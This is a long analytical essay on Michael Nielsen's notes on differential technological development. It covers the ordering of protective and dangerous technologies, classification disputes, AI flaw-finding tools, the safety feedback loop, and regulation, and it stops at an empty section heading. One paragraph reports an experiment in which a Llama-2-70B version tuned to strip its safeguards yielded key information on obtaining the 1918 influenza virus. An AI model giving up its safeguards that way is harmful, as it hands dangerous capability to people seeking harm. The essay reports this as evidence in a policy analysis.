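# Michael Nielsen's "Notes on Differential Technological Development": can protective technology be put ahead of dangerous technology?

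## The essay and the goal it sets

Differential technological development (DTD) is the idea that a society should slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. For example, its supporters want to speed up work on vaccines and disease sensors, and to delay or prevent biological weapons. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in 2002. Interest in it has grown with worries about synthetic biology and about artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning an AI system that can rapidly learn to do nearly all human intellectual tasks far better than people do.

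In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, the physicist Michael Nielsen makes differential technological development (DTD) a goal for a whole society and asks what stands in the way. He published the essay on 13 January 2024 and added a note six days later because he thought the first version had blurred its main point. He argues that civilisation gives DTD too low a priority, since the feedback through which people notice harm and make a technology safer works badly for many kinds of risk. Nielsen calls the notes "rough preliminary thinking", written mainly for his own use, and says they contain "not so much solutions as better-formulated problems". He also leaves aside how far DTD differs from older ideas in safety engineering and sustainability.

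Nielsen's reasons for writing the essay were partly personal. In *Which Future?* (2026), he recalls working on quantum computing at Los Alamos in the late 1990s, writing a book about neural networks between 2011 and 2015, and attending OpenAI's founding meeting in 2015, after which he declined further involvement in the company. He is now at the Astera Institute, whose motto is "The future, faster." In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), he describes a crisis that followed his years in AI. He had come to think that science and technology might carry existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, and he considered changing careers and taking his book offline. In 2023 he set aside a few weeks to decide what he thought about the risk from ASI. This took several months and led to *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial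 Superintelligence* (2023). The DTD essay belongs to the same series.

### Why the order of invention matters

Bostrom (2002) argued in *Existential Risks* that a ban probably cannot stop people from developing a technology with large commercial potential, and that with something like a self-replicating nanobot "even a single breach could be terminal". But he thought people could affect the speed of development and perhaps the sequence. So he proposed that they try to "retard the implementation of dangerous technologies and accelerate implementation of beneficial technologies", with special weight on "those that ameliorate the hazards posed by other technologies".

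Bostrom restated the principle in a 2019 paper, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, which Nielsen (2023) quotes at length in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. In the later version, Bostrom advises slowing "dangerous and harmful technologies", especially ones that "raise the level of existential risk", and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce existential risks "posed by nature or by other technologies". This version adds natural hazards, and it calls for slowing the development of dangerous technologies, where the 2002 version called for slowing their implementation. Holding a finished design back from use therefore satisfies the 2002 wording but not the 2019 one, because the design has already been developed.

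Bostrom argues that even if people will eventually invent everything they can, slowing a technology isn't pointless, because the order in which technologies arrive could still decide the outcome. His main example in *Existential Risks* is nanotechnology. He imagines that a leading laboratory builds a general assembler, a device that can make a large range of objects to atomic precision, and that other laboratories are close behind. In this scenario, a destructive replicator is much easier to design than an "immune system" against replicators, and plans for one are already on the internet. If assemblers spread before the defence is ready, somebody will eventually release a replicator and destroy the biosphere. If the defence is in place first, it can stop the same replicator.

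Bostrom gives no formula, but a simple one fits his argument. Let $O$ be the year in which many independent groups can build the weapon, and $D$ the year in which a defence is in place. If $D$ comes later, the world is exposed for $D - O$ years. With a constant risk $h$ of catastrophe per exposed year, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is $e^{-h(D-O)}$. If the risk is 5% a year, a figure invented for illustration, that chance is about 37% over twenty exposed years and about 78% over five. The chance depends only on the length of the gap, so delaying the weapon by a year helps as much as having the defence a year sooner, which is why the principle calls for both.

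All of this assumes that a defence can be found. Bostrom's 2019 paper considers the possibility that none will be found in time. His Vulnerable World Hypothesis holds that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world acquires much stronger policing and global governance than it has. Nielsen writes instead about "recipes for ruin", simple and cheap procedures with which an individual or small group could do catastrophic damage to humanity. Nobody knows of one today. He expects that people will find some under present institutions, but says this is an intuition, which he thinks physicists and chemists are more likely to share than economists. If no defence can stop a recipe, which he then calls "dominant", developing technologies in a better order can only delay the damage.

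Nielsen does not accept the premise that technologies are inevitable. In *Which Future?* he grants that the early stages of technology may be more or less fixed, but argues that the number of possible technologies later grows exponentially, so people will never invent most of them. If he is right, a society has some say over which dangers it meets, as well as the order in which it meets them, and Bostrom's argument about order is the minimum case for DTD.

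### From aligned machines to an aligned society

The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave an early statement of the AI alignment problem on the website Edge in 2014. As Nielsen quotes him, Russell thought regulating basic research was both infeasible and misdirected. He wanted the field to change its goal from building pure intelligence to building intelligence "provably aligned with human values". He thought researchers should treat this alignment as an intrinsic part of AI, much as fusion researchers treat containment as an intrinsic part of their work.

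Nielsen applies the word "alignment" to society rather than to machines. His strong Alignment Problem is how to bring a liberal society to the point where it "strongly prioritizes DTD" without giving up its liberal values. Russell addresses his proposal to AI researchers, while Nielsen addresses his to everyone whose money, votes or rules decide which technologies get built. The requirement to preserve liberal values also has no counterpart in Russell's statement.

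Nielsen prefers his version partly because it covers AI systems that other people build later, with other values. He calls this the stability problem. Even if a team makes its own system respect human values, its enemies can build one that doesn't, and small teams with limited resources can often beat a frontier system a few years after its release. Because militaries are interested in AI, he doubts that all advanced systems will ever share one set of values. The December 2024 essay adds an experiment by the biologist Kevin Esvelt's group, in which participants asked two versions of the language model Llama-2-70B how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus. The ordinary version mostly refused, but a version tuned to remove its safeguards gave some participants nearly all the key information. Nielsen concedes that they could have found it by other routes, perhaps more slowly. The result is good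 evidence that people can remove safeguards from models whose weights anyone can download, but weaker evidence that they can do so with closed models.

But including a problem in a goal does not solve it, and Nielsen says that how to achieve stability "is not at all clear". The goal's wording also doesn't fit the problem. A liberal society that gives DTD a strong priority governs only its own laboratories, and it was the laboratories of rival states that made alignment unstable.

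He also values the breadth of the goal, which covers biological, nuclear and climate risk, computer security, and risks that nobody has yet identified, while Russell's covers only AI. This breadth is useful to anyone who has to divide a budget between fields. It also makes the goal harder to check. A researcher can at least try to test whether one AI system does what its user intends, but no comparable test exists for a society's whole stance towards technology.

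### Does the goal entail a solution?

Nielsen's boldest claim is that solving the strong Alignment Problem would also solve the ordinary one. He reasons that successful alignment work is an example of differential technological development (DTD), so a society that prioritises DTD must prioritise alignment work and slow or pause AI capabilities that set it back.

This goal commits a society to effort but doesn't guarantee success, since a society can put its best people on a problem and still fail because the problem is too hard or time runs out. Slowing dangerous technology guarantees more than speeding up protective technology does. If a society held back ASI until somebody knew how to align it, it would never run an unaligned one. That guarantee is weaker than a solution, because it also holds if researchers fail and nobody builds ASI, and it lasts only as long as the society can enforce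 the wait, including on people outside its borders. As worded in January 2024, then, the goal requires a solution to AI alignment without providing one.

Nielsen qualifies his claim slightly by requiring that the goal be "correctly formulated". He had tried a formulation that asked society "to ensure net risks remain manageable". An out-of-control ASI is not a manageable risk, so a society that met this goal would certainly have dealt with AI alignment somehow. He found the wording "interestingly vacuous" and dropped it. I think he identified the difficulty correctly. A goal stated as an outcome entails every result we want without telling anyone what to do, and restating it as a priority gives people something to do but no longer guarantees those results.

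### From priority to sufficiency

The goal has kept changing since Nielsen first stated it in December 2023. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he observed that Bostrom and the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin (in a 2023 manifesto) wanted protective technology to come first but left open how to make markets favour it. Nielsen did not want collective safety to depend on altruism alone, so he proposed aligning "liberal values and institutions, including the market" with differential technological development (DTD). He pointed out that people can redesign a market that fails to promote the good.

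A month later, Nielsen used the phrase "strongly prioritizes". He had considered "absolutely prioritizes" but rejected it, fearing it could lead to a culture that puts safety above everything, to its own long-run detriment. Yet by December 2024 he was describing the problem as "aligning a civilization so it ensures differential technological development, while preserving liberal values", and "ensures" is close to the absolute version he had been wary of. The change from a society to a civilisation helps with the problem of rival laboratories, at least on paper. In the same essay, Nielsen introduced the word "coceleration" for developing safety and capabilities together, with safety kept sufficiently supplied. He calls it a verb form of DTD, but the emphasis is different. Bostrom wanted some technologies to go slower, whereas a cocelerationist can let everything go faster provided that safety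 keeps up. Nielsen says he had begun as an instinctive decelerationist eighteen months before.

Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, then treated technical alignment, which is work on AI systems themselves to make them do what users intend without unacceptable side effects, as a subsidiary goal. He compared it to arm strength in a swimmer. Stronger arms help, but a swimmer who aims only for arm strength ends up built like a weightlifter. His Astera colleague Steve Byrnes objected that if one ASI comes to dominate the world, alignment is the main goal. Nielsen answered that it would still be a subsidiary goal, and one that companies will keep well resourced because it makes their products better. That is a fair point about where the next researcher should work, but it does not fully answer Byrnes, since in a world with a single dominant system nearly everything would depend on that system's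 goals.

By February 2026, Nielsen no longer used the term DTD in stating the goal. In *Which Future?* he asks how a civilisation can keep producing enough safety "to flourish and defend itself from threats" without losing its humane values. He explicitly includes technical alignment as one part of this.

Sufficiency compares the safety a civilisation has with the power of what it has built, whereas DTD compares rates. Protective technology can grow faster than dangerous technology for years and still leave the world badly exposed, if it started far enough behind. Sufficiency also counts laws, norms and inspections as safety, and it makes sense as a goal without first sorting each technology as protective or dangerous. The drawback is that Nielsen has returned part of the way to the outcome-style wording he called vacuous. Sufficient safety is enough by definition, and there is no unit in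 which to measure it. He anticipated the complaint in December 2024, when he borrowed a joke the computer scientist Alan Kay had made about interfaces and asked whether one should order safety by the pound or by the yard. He defends using "safety" as an aggregate noun because it makes people ask whether institutions undersupply it. DTD remains more usable for choosing between two projects, and sufficiency is better for judging whether all the projects together are enough.

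### Successors would inherit the problem

Some people welcome the possibility that ASI will replace humanity, because they think it would mean the better intelligence had won. Nielsen cites a *New York Times* account in which Google co-founder Larry Page called Elon Musk a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life. Nielsen has some sympathy with parts of this outlook but rejects the idea that it removes the problem. He argues that the danger comes from the power that technology confers, whoever holds it, and that a posthuman society would probably hold more. Its members would have to protect themselves from one another and from whatever they built next. In the later version of the argument, he asks what would stop the machines in the *Terminator* films from turning on each other once they had won.

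The argument is strongest against people who imagine a future with many posthuman agents. A single dominant mind would have no rivals to fear, though it might still stumble on a dangerous technology or build a successor it could not control. Only the safety half of the goal applies to a posthuman future, because a society of machines need not care about liberal values. Nielsen adds two doubts of his own. Some very powerful protective technology might make things easier for the successors than for us. He also says that he does not know how to reconcile the long decline in murder, disease and war with the idea that danger rises as technology advances.

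Nielsen is equally open about what the strong Alignment Problem leaves undecided. It does not settle which technologies count as DTD or how strong their priority should be. He thinks the present priority is too weak and an absolute one would do long-run damage. The right level is supposed to lie somewhere in between, but he offers no way to find it. He also does not say which liberal values are immutable and which just happen to be ours. This matters in practice because a government that wanted more surveillance in the name of safety would start by disputing which values are immutable. His only later guidance is a footnote in which he suspects that a broad reading is best, because our descendants, "carbon-based and otherwise", may hold values very different from those that seem reasonable now.

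## Deciding which technologies count as protective

A foundation that accepts DTD as a goal still has to choose between grant applications, and Nielsen doubts that the concept is clear enough to guide the choice. People often shorten it to putting defence before offence. That works for some existing technologies, such as flame-retardant building materials and better aircraft engineering, which clearly make people safer. But the term is meant to help with new technologies and their effects over decades. Nielsen found that well-informed people disagreed about these, often while each thought the answer obvious. He worries that money given in the name of DTD could create more problems than it solves.

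Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, argues that a technology isn't necessarily offensive just because one group can use it to kill people in another. A group can kill people by withholding a vaccine, for example, but that doesn't make the vaccine an offensive technology. He finds it easier to ask whose interest a technology serves, though this is also hard to judge, since people who spread misinformation often sincerely believe they are helping.

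### Five disputed technologies

A second-strike force consists of nuclear weapons that would survive an enemy's attack and let a country retaliate. It can devastate another country, but its purpose is to deter that country from attacking. Nielsen thinks the balance between protection and danger depends on the owner's institutions, military doctrine and relations with other states, and on how easily the owner could use the same weapons to strike first.

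Ronald Reagan's proposed "Star Wars" shield against long-range missiles is also hard to classify, even though a shield would not itself kill anyone. Many analysts argued that it would make the United States less vulnerable to retaliation, and so more likely to strike first, and that it might provoke the Soviet Union to act rashly. A small shield that could stop one accidental launch, but not a full retaliation, would avoid most of this problem.

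Brain-computer interfaces might strengthen human thinking and put people on a more equal footing with ASI. They might also let companies, governments or hackers influence what people think. Nielsen expects the outcome to depend on choices developers make early, such as who owns the system, how secure it is, and whether open-source versions exist.

Nielsen considers vaccines protective on the whole. The exception he can imagine is a state developing a vaccine as part of a biological weapons programme, so that it can release a disease to which its own people are immune. A vaccine available to everyone would not give the state this advantage.

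Geoengineering could limit the damage from climate change. But the climate scientist Alan Robock has identified several risks, including disruption of the Indian monsoon, which could disrupt the food supply of a large part of humanity. Nielsen overstates the disagreement when he says that Bostrom treated geoengineering as obviously offensive in 2019. Bostrom warned only against forms that would let "random individuals" alter the climate drastically on their own, whereas Robock's concern applies even if a responsible government is in charge.

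In most of these cases the protective and dangerous versions use much the same equipment but differ in who controls it, who else has it, and how rivals respond. So a funder has to judge each project together with its owner and likely users, rather than label all "missile defence" or "neurotechnology" at once. Buterin, whom Nielsen quotes, accepts that any such classification will be imperfect and compares the difficulty to defining freedom. That is a reasonable answer for vaccines, where the doubtful cases are rare, but less reassuring for nuclear forces, where the doubt concerns their main use and a mistake would do the most harm.

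### Bostrom's case for early superintelligence

Opinion on ASI itself has changed even more. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom put it among the technologies "especially worth promoting". He granted that it was dangerous, but thought people would have to face the danger eventually. He argued that getting ASI early would reduce other risks, because it could advise on policy and speed up nanotechnology, which would shorten the period between the first dangerous replicators and an adequate defence. Developing nanotechnology first would do little to make ASI safer.

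Nielsen replies that if ASI helps offence more than defence, it "simply makes the situation worse". This is too strong as he words it, because the result depends on how much more ASI helps offence. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that without ASI the replicators are ten years away and the defence is thirty, which leaves the world exposed for twenty years. If ASI makes both kinds of work five times faster, they take two and six years, and the exposure falls to four years. If it makes offensive work five times faster but only doubles the speed of defensive work, the defence takes fifteen years and the exposure falls to thirteen. But if offensive work gets the same speedup and defensive work speeds up by only a fifth, the defence takes twenty-five years and the exposure grows to twenty-three.

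The last case is a realistic worry because an attacker needs only one working weapon, while defenders have to install their protection almost everywhere, and faster thinking does little to speed up installation. The calculation also leaves out the danger from ASI itself. Even if that danger is unavoidable, facing it sooner leaves people less time to prepare.

Nielsen suspects that few people today would count work on ASI as DTD, and he wonders whether the label follows public worry. Around 2002, more people were publicly worried about nanotechnology than about ASI, and now more are worried about ASI. If the label does follow public worry, a funder's list of protective technologies may partly reflect which dangers were in the news when the funder drew it up.

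### Sorting by function and by control

*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) replaces offence and defence with four categories, each relative to a specific risk. A technology can increase the risk, or it can be a safety, defensive or substitute technology that reduces it. Sandberg's chapter *Differential Technology Development*, based partly on that paper, defines the three protective kinds. Safety technologies modify the risky technology itself, as carbon capture does with fossil-fuel power plants. Defensive technologies, such as seat belts and airbags, reduce the harm without changing the underlying technology. Substitutes, such as the replacements for ozone-depleting chemicals, provide the same benefit with less risk. The peer-reviewed version of the 2022 paper, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), keeps the categories but renames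 the approach.

To use these categories, a funder has to say which risk it wants to reduce, which is better than asking whether a technology is defensive in general. But the categories don't settle the case of the missile shield. The shield is defensive against incoming missiles, since it protects cities without changing the missiles, but it also increases the risk of a first strike, so someone still has to weigh one risk against the other.

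Sandberg thinks people can evaluate a protective technology well if it acts directly on the problem, but badly if its effects pass through several stages or it has many uses. A shield affects the chance of war through what rival leaders expect, so a funder should distrust any confident claim that it is protective or dangerous. *Beyond Defensive Technology*, an online essay, similarly argues that a country with better bunkers may start more wars. It defines defensive technologies as those that preserve the status quo, so their value depends on what they preserve. For example, techniques that stop people from tricking AI models into misbehaving protect the public from criminals, but they could also protect a dictator's monitoring software from dissidents.

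Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, wants people to accelerate technologies that favour defence and don't hand more power to central authorities. The second condition would rule out the dictator. Buterin argues that spreading power without favouring defence leaves the world at constant risk of catastrophe, or of someone taking permanent control as its protector, but that centralised defence can make the centre itself the source of danger. One of his examples is the World Health Organization, which for years did not acknowledge that Covid is airborne.

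Brain-computer interfaces are a good way to try out the second test. Buterin hopes they will bring humans and AI systems into close partnership, but he regrets that the leading projects are proprietary. A funder who followed d/acc would support an open-source interface and turn down a closed one, a choice the four categories would not have settled. Nielsen doubts that openness is enough, because only a tiny fraction of people can modify open-source software in practice, and everyone else has to accept what the toolmakers provide. So d/acc helps the funder choose the better version of the technology, but it doesn't show that this version is safe enough to build.

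Decentralisation can also be undesirable. A way of cooling the planet that any individual could afford would be highly decentralised, and it is what Bostrom warned against. Nielsen's broader objection is that d/acc includes no way to avoid discovering recipes for ruin. If such recipes exist, he thinks people are safe only as long as nobody knows them.

### A head start for defenders

The same AI tool for finding software flaws can be protective or dangerous, because defenders can use its output to fix the flaws and attackers can use it to choose targets. Bostrom's 2002 paper treats advances that help offence and defence equally as neutral, unless a country "we identify as responsible" makes them. Such a tool can still favour defence if defenders get it first.

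Suppose, for illustration, that attackers without the tool find 10 flaws in a piece of software, and the tool finds 80, including those 10. Defenders get the tool first and patch a share $p$ of the 80. Attackers then get it too and can use the remaining $80(1-p)$. If defenders patch 60%, attackers can use 32 flaws, more than three times as many as without the tool, but if defenders patch 95%, attackers can use only 4. Defenders break even when they patch 87.5%, because then $80(1-p) = 10$.

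In general, if attackers find $A$ flaws without the tool and the tool finds $T$, defenders must patch a share of $1 - A/T$ to break even. This share rises with $T$, so a better tool is harder to use safely. If the tool in the example found 800 flaws, defenders would have to patch 98.75% of them. The example treats all flaws as equally serious and assumes that defenders would not have fixed any of the original 10 without the tool.

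It also compares the tool with a world that never gets it. If another developer would release the same tool next year anyway, withholding it leaves 80 flaws unpatched, and patching even 60% of them is a large gain. So whether the tool counts as protective depends on whether holding it back would have kept it from attackers. Bostrom's argument for early superintelligence depends on the same kind of assumption.

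Defenders have only until attackers get a comparable model. Barry estimated this delay for the research group Epoch AI in October 2026, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The best open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute tested slightly older models and, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, estimated a delay of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In the example, defenders with six or seven months would need to patch 10 to 12 flaws a month to break even. They may have less time, because some attackers will find ways to misuse closed models.

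Anthropic has tried giving defenders first access. In April 2026 it began letting about fifty partners use Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public, to find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. According to its *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, the model rated 6,202 of the flaws it found in those projects as high or critical in severity. Reviewers checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 1,094 were that serious. At that rate, the total would be nearly 3,900. Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 75.

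That is 14% of the flaws reported. But an attacker with the same model would also find the unreported ones, so the figure to compare with the example is roughly 75 out of 3,900, or about 2%. Anthropic says that the 90 days it normally allows before disclosure had not run out, and that it had probably missed some patches. It also admits that maintainers were overloaded and that some had asked it to slow down. Organisations that repaired their own code did much better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, and Anthropic's business customers patched more than 2,100 in three weeks with the help of a publicly available model.

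The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that developers had patched almost none of the flaws and that Anthropic refused to release details. He also denied that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. If he is right, attackers may already have had comparable tools, leaving defenders little or no head start. But he gives no evidence for this in the post, and Mozilla found more than ten times as many flaws with Mythos as it had two versions earlier with an older Claude model. His complaint about secrecy is harder to answer, because although Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws, doing so also prevents outsiders from checking how well defenders are using their time.

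Patches can also help attackers by pointing them to flaws they would never have found otherwise. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, reports that an open-weight model, GLM 5.3, built working attacks from Firefox fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. It did this for six releases at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. In the example, then, a flaw should count as patched only when users have installed the fix.

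A head start of six or seven months from April 2026 would end in October or November. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes a wave of critical flaw disclosures in October that became known as "Black October" and strained the specialists who respond to attacks. The disclosures don't necessarily show that the head start had run out, because defenders as well as attackers disclose flaws, and Lambert thinks the strain may be a sign that the system is working. Risky Business News' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* agrees with a warning from the Five Eyes security agencies that nobody can keep these capabilities from malicious actors any longer. That is a good reason not to rely on restricted access for long, but a few months still help anyone who can patch quickly.

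Restricted access also brings d/acc's two tests, defence and decentralisation, into conflict. Anthropic's project favours defence, but one company chose which defenders got access. Giving everyone access would have been more decentralised, but it would have ended the defenders' head start.

### Judging again, or waiting

A slow patching team or a new owner can turn a protective technology into a dangerous one. Nielsen recommends that funders regularly re-evaluate whether a line of work counts as DTD, using independent evaluations from diverse sources. He is also interested in prediction markets, where people bet on future events, and in historical surveys of technologies that had surprising consequences.

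Regular re-evaluation is of little use when nobody can reverse the first decision. In the 1960s the Soviet scientist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked on surfaces that do not reflect radar. As Sandberg tells it, military censors saw no reason to keep the work secret, and American engineers translated his book and used it in the stealth bomber project. Soviet officials might have recognised the mistake in a later review, but they could not have undone the book's publication.

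Diverse judges are useful if they pool their opinions. Sandberg points out that they can also help when they act separately, because a good protective project needs only one funder to recognise its value. However, this also makes it easier for a harmful project to get funded. If each of ten funders independently has a 5% chance of mistaking a harmful project for a protective one, the chance that at least one funds it is about 40%.

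Prediction markets would be poor at estimating the risks that matter most here, because nobody can collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct and few traders want to tie up money for thirty years. A market could do better on a narrower question, such as how many reported software flaws maintainers will patch within 90 days.

Funders would at least learn from historical surveys to be suspicious of inventors' predictions about their own technologies. When someone asked Hiram Maxim whether his machine gun would make war more terrible, he answered that it would make war impossible. But historians can study only technologies that people have built and survived, so their surveys are a poor guide to something as new as ASI.

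Nielsen is also tempted by a rival policy of giving up long-range classification and responding only to problems that are imminent or that people can model well. This policy would still allow some early work. Researchers are already developing encryption that can withstand quantum computers, for example, because they understand how such machines would break today's codes. But the policy would miss dangers that people don't understand well until there is too little time left to build a defence. Open-source software faced a danger like this in 2026. AI could find flaws within weeks, but fixing them usually depended on volunteers, and it is hard to recruit and train many more volunteers in six months. A funder could have started paying for more maintainers years earlier, without having to predict which tool would find the flaws.

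## Finding where markets fail to supply safety

Protective work can be a poor use of a funder's money if companies would have done it anyway. Nielsen looks for the work that companies leave undone by examining what he calls the safety loop, the process by which people notice harm from a technology and make it safer.

The loop starts when a product hurts somebody. People notice the harm, trace it to the product, and make the manufacturer pay, usually by buying from a competitor or suing. So the manufacturer changes the design, and competitors copy the change to avoid losing customers in the same way. Nielsen adds that manufacturers often anticipate this, which is why many products are safe before anyone buys one.

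### A checklist for gaps

The loop works best when customers themselves suffer the harm, at once and obviously. Nielsen lists the conditions under which it tends to fail, and a funder can turn them into questions:

1. Does the harm fall on third parties, or on something everyone shares, such as the atmosphere?
2. Does it take years to appear?
3. Is it hard to see or measure?
4. Do so many people share it that none of them has much reason to act?
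5. Does the technology damage something that nobody owns, so that nobody can sue or charge for the damage?

His December 2024 list also includes damage to norms and values. Economists often reduce the list to "externalities", meaning harms that a sale imposes on people who took no part in it. Nielsen thinks this leaves too much out. Cigarettes, for example, mainly harm the people who buy them, but the harm takes decades to appear.

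A simple model, which isn't Nielsen's, shows how the conditions combine. Let $H$ be the harm that a safety measure would prevent, $s$ the share of it whose victims can make the company pay, $p$ the chance that people trace the harm to the product, and $t$ the number of years until they do. A company that discounts future money at a yearly rate $r$ will spend at most

$$\frac{s\,p\,H}{(1+r)^t}$$

on the measure. Harm to third parties, thinly spread harm and missing property rights all lower $s$. Harm that is hard to see lowers $p$, and a long delay raises $t$.

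Suppose, with invented numbers, that a measure would prevent $100 million of harm and that the company discounts at 10% a year. If every victim is a customer and there is a 90% chance that people trace the harm within a year, the company will spend up to $82 million. If the chance is only 20% and the harm takes thirty years to come out, the limit falls to about $1.1 million. If only a tenth of the harm also falls on people who can make the company pay, the limit falls to about $115,000. Because the terms multiply, several mild weaknesses in the loop can leave a harm as neglected as one severe weakness does.

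Nielsen uses the term "non-market safety" for safety that companies have no short-term commercial interest in providing. One of his examples is seat-belt laws, which many car companies opposed for a long time.

### Who found the Comet's fault?

Nielsen's main example of a feedback loop that worked is the de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet airliner. Comets crashed, sales never recovered, and other manufacturers learned to build much safer jets. This outline is right, but buyers contributed less to the improvement in safety than it implies.

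Only one Comet broke up in mid-air in the first year after the aircraft's introduction in 1952, not three as Nielsen writes in *Which Future?*. It broke up near Calcutta on 2 May 1953, killing all 43 people on board, according to *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, a page by the FAA, the US aviation regulator. The second break-up happened off Elba on 10 January 1954 and the third near Naples on 8 April, almost two years after the Comet entered service. In his 2024 essays, Nielsen says only that three Comets crashed in the first year. That may be closer to the truth, since This Day in Aviation lists the Elba aircraft as the fourth Comet lost in just over fourteen months, and two of those four had not broken up in mid-air.

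The loop was slow because nobody could trace the harm to its cause. After the Calcutta crash, investigators thought that either storm gusts or the pilot's over-controlling had overstressed the aircraft. The day after the Elba crash, the airline BOAC suspended its Comet passenger flights, according to the RAF Museum's *British Civil Aviation in 1954*. De Havilland's engineers recommended more than sixty modifications without knowing the cause. Comets resumed flying, and another crashed near Naples three months after the Elba crash.

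The British state then did most of the work of finding the fault. Prime Minister Winston Churchill ordered an inquiry, and Time's *The Fate of Yoke Peter* describes the Royal Aircraft Establishment, a government laboratory at Farnborough, working on the case night and day. Its researchers repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure in a Comet's cabin to simulate the strain of many flights. After 3,060 cycles the fuselage failed at the corner of a squarish escape-hatch window. Aerossurance's *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety* calls this the pivotal evidence for metal fatigue, the growth of cracks under repeated strain. Meanwhile the Royal Navy raised most of the Elba aircraft from the sea, and the wreckage showed the same basic type of failure. The government told Parliament that the navy and the laboratory had "made possible the discovery of the cause" (Hansard,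 1955).

The Elba Comet cracked around the hatches for its direction-finding equipment, according to the Science Museum's *Section of upper fuselage of Comet G-ALYP showing fatigue cracks*. Nielsen originally blamed the Comet's square windows, but he added a correction on 16 March 2026 after Soren Bjornstad told him that this was a myth that came from misreading the accident report. The myth is understandable, because the test fuselage did fail at a window corner.

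Passengers and airlines could see that the Comet was dangerous, though not why, and this gave manufacturers a strong market incentive to make jets safer. Much of the knowledge they needed came from a public body, which investigated at the state's expense and published its findings for every manufacturer to use. De Havilland also had good reason to look for the fault, but much less reason to explain it to competitors.

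Later airline history fits Nielsen's account better. He says deaths per passenger have fallen roughly fiftyfold in fifty years, and he counts Boeing's billion-dollar losses over the 737 MAX as an example of the loop working. He once asked the deputy head of safety at a major airline what single change he would make if he could make any. The man chose rear-facing seats, which would be very slightly safer, but airlines won't install them because passengers hate them. Nielsen takes this as a sign of how strongly the market favours safety in aviation, presumably because the best remaining improvement was so small. The example also shows that the market stops supplying safety when customers would rather have something else.

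### Refrigerants, where the loop worked and then failed

Early refrigerators used ammonia, which sometimes leaked and killed people. The victims were often the owners, and the cause was obvious, so manufacturers switched to chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were much safer to have in a kitchen. But CFCs damaged the ozone layer, and this harm met every condition on the checklist. It took decades to understand, was invisible without instruments, and affected the whole world, including people who had never owned a refrigerator. Nobody owned the ozone layer. Customers therefore had no reason to pay more for a refrigerator that didn't damage it.

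Governments addressed this problem with the Vienna Convention and then the Montreal Protocol, which required a worldwide switch away from CFCs, largely to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). Nielsen says the chemical company DuPont made this much easier. It was the world's largest maker of CFCs and could have fought the treaty, but after some hesitation it supported the switch. It had begun looking for substitutes more than a decade earlier and expected to sell a lot of HFCs. Other manufacturers followed. Nielsen wonders whether every UN member would have ratified the treaties if DuPont had opposed them.

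But DuPont's interest depended on the treaty. Without it, a more expensive substitute would have been a bad product, no matter how early the company had started work on it. The treaty turned non-market safety into something a company could sell. HFCs are strong greenhouse gases, however, and in 2016 governments agreed to cut them too.

The loop could not close until scientists had shown people a harm they could not see for themselves. Nielsen notices, here and in nuclear arms control, that the worse people expect a threat to be, the better they respond. This is encouraging for threats that everyone recognises, but less so for ASI, where experts disagree about the danger and where, he says, some companies spread doubt about it out of self-interest.

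### Did safer institutions slow growth?

If governments have been closing loops like this since the 1960s, the effort might show up in economic statistics. Total factor productivity, the part of output that more labour and capital cannot explain, has grown much more slowly since about 1970. The economist Tyler Cowen called this period the Great Stagnation, and many economists infer that innovation has slowed. Nielsen suggests that this may partly be the start of a "Great Realignment", in which societies give up some growth for better ways of managing risk. Companies introduced leaded petrol, asbestos, the pesticide DDT and CFCs with little oversight, whereas a comparable product today would have to get past bodies such as the US Environmental Protection Agency.

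The economist Robert Gordon explains the slowdown differently. He argues that people can invent the most important technologies only once, and that most of them, including the internal combustion engine, refrigeration and aeroplanes, either appeared or became widespread between 1870 and 1970. Both explanations can be partly true. Nielsen offers his only as a plausible contributor and doesn't estimate how much of the slowdown it explains.

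Rules that only add to costs are unlikely to explain much of the stagnation. Suppose productivity growth fell from 2% a year to 1%. After fifty years, productivity would be 39% lower than on the old path. To account for that, filters, inspections and paperwork would have to use up nearly two-fifths of potential output, and most rules raise costs once rather than every year. Nielsen's conjecture can explain a large share only if regulation stopped people from inventing things or using them. This may have happened with nuclear power. Nielsen thinks public opposition made some kinds of nuclear technology so expensive to develop that nobody did. But he leaves open whether that was good for humanity, and if it wasn't, the result was stagnation without any realignment.

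Comparing countries that regulated early with those that regulated late would help, but this is hard because, as Nielsen mentions, many of the American regulatory changes had counterparts elsewhere at about the same time. Comparing industries may be easier. If Nielsen is right, productivity should have slowed most in the industries with the strictest new safety rules, whereas Gordon's explanation would also predict a slowdown in lightly regulated industries whose great inventions were already in use.

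Productivity figures also leave out most of the benefits of safety rules. A factory that fits a filter to its chimney uses more capital to make the same goods, so its measured productivity falls even if its neighbours live longer. A slowdown in measured productivity is therefore weak evidence about whether societies have made a good or bad trade by adopting such rules.

### What AI companies will pay to fix

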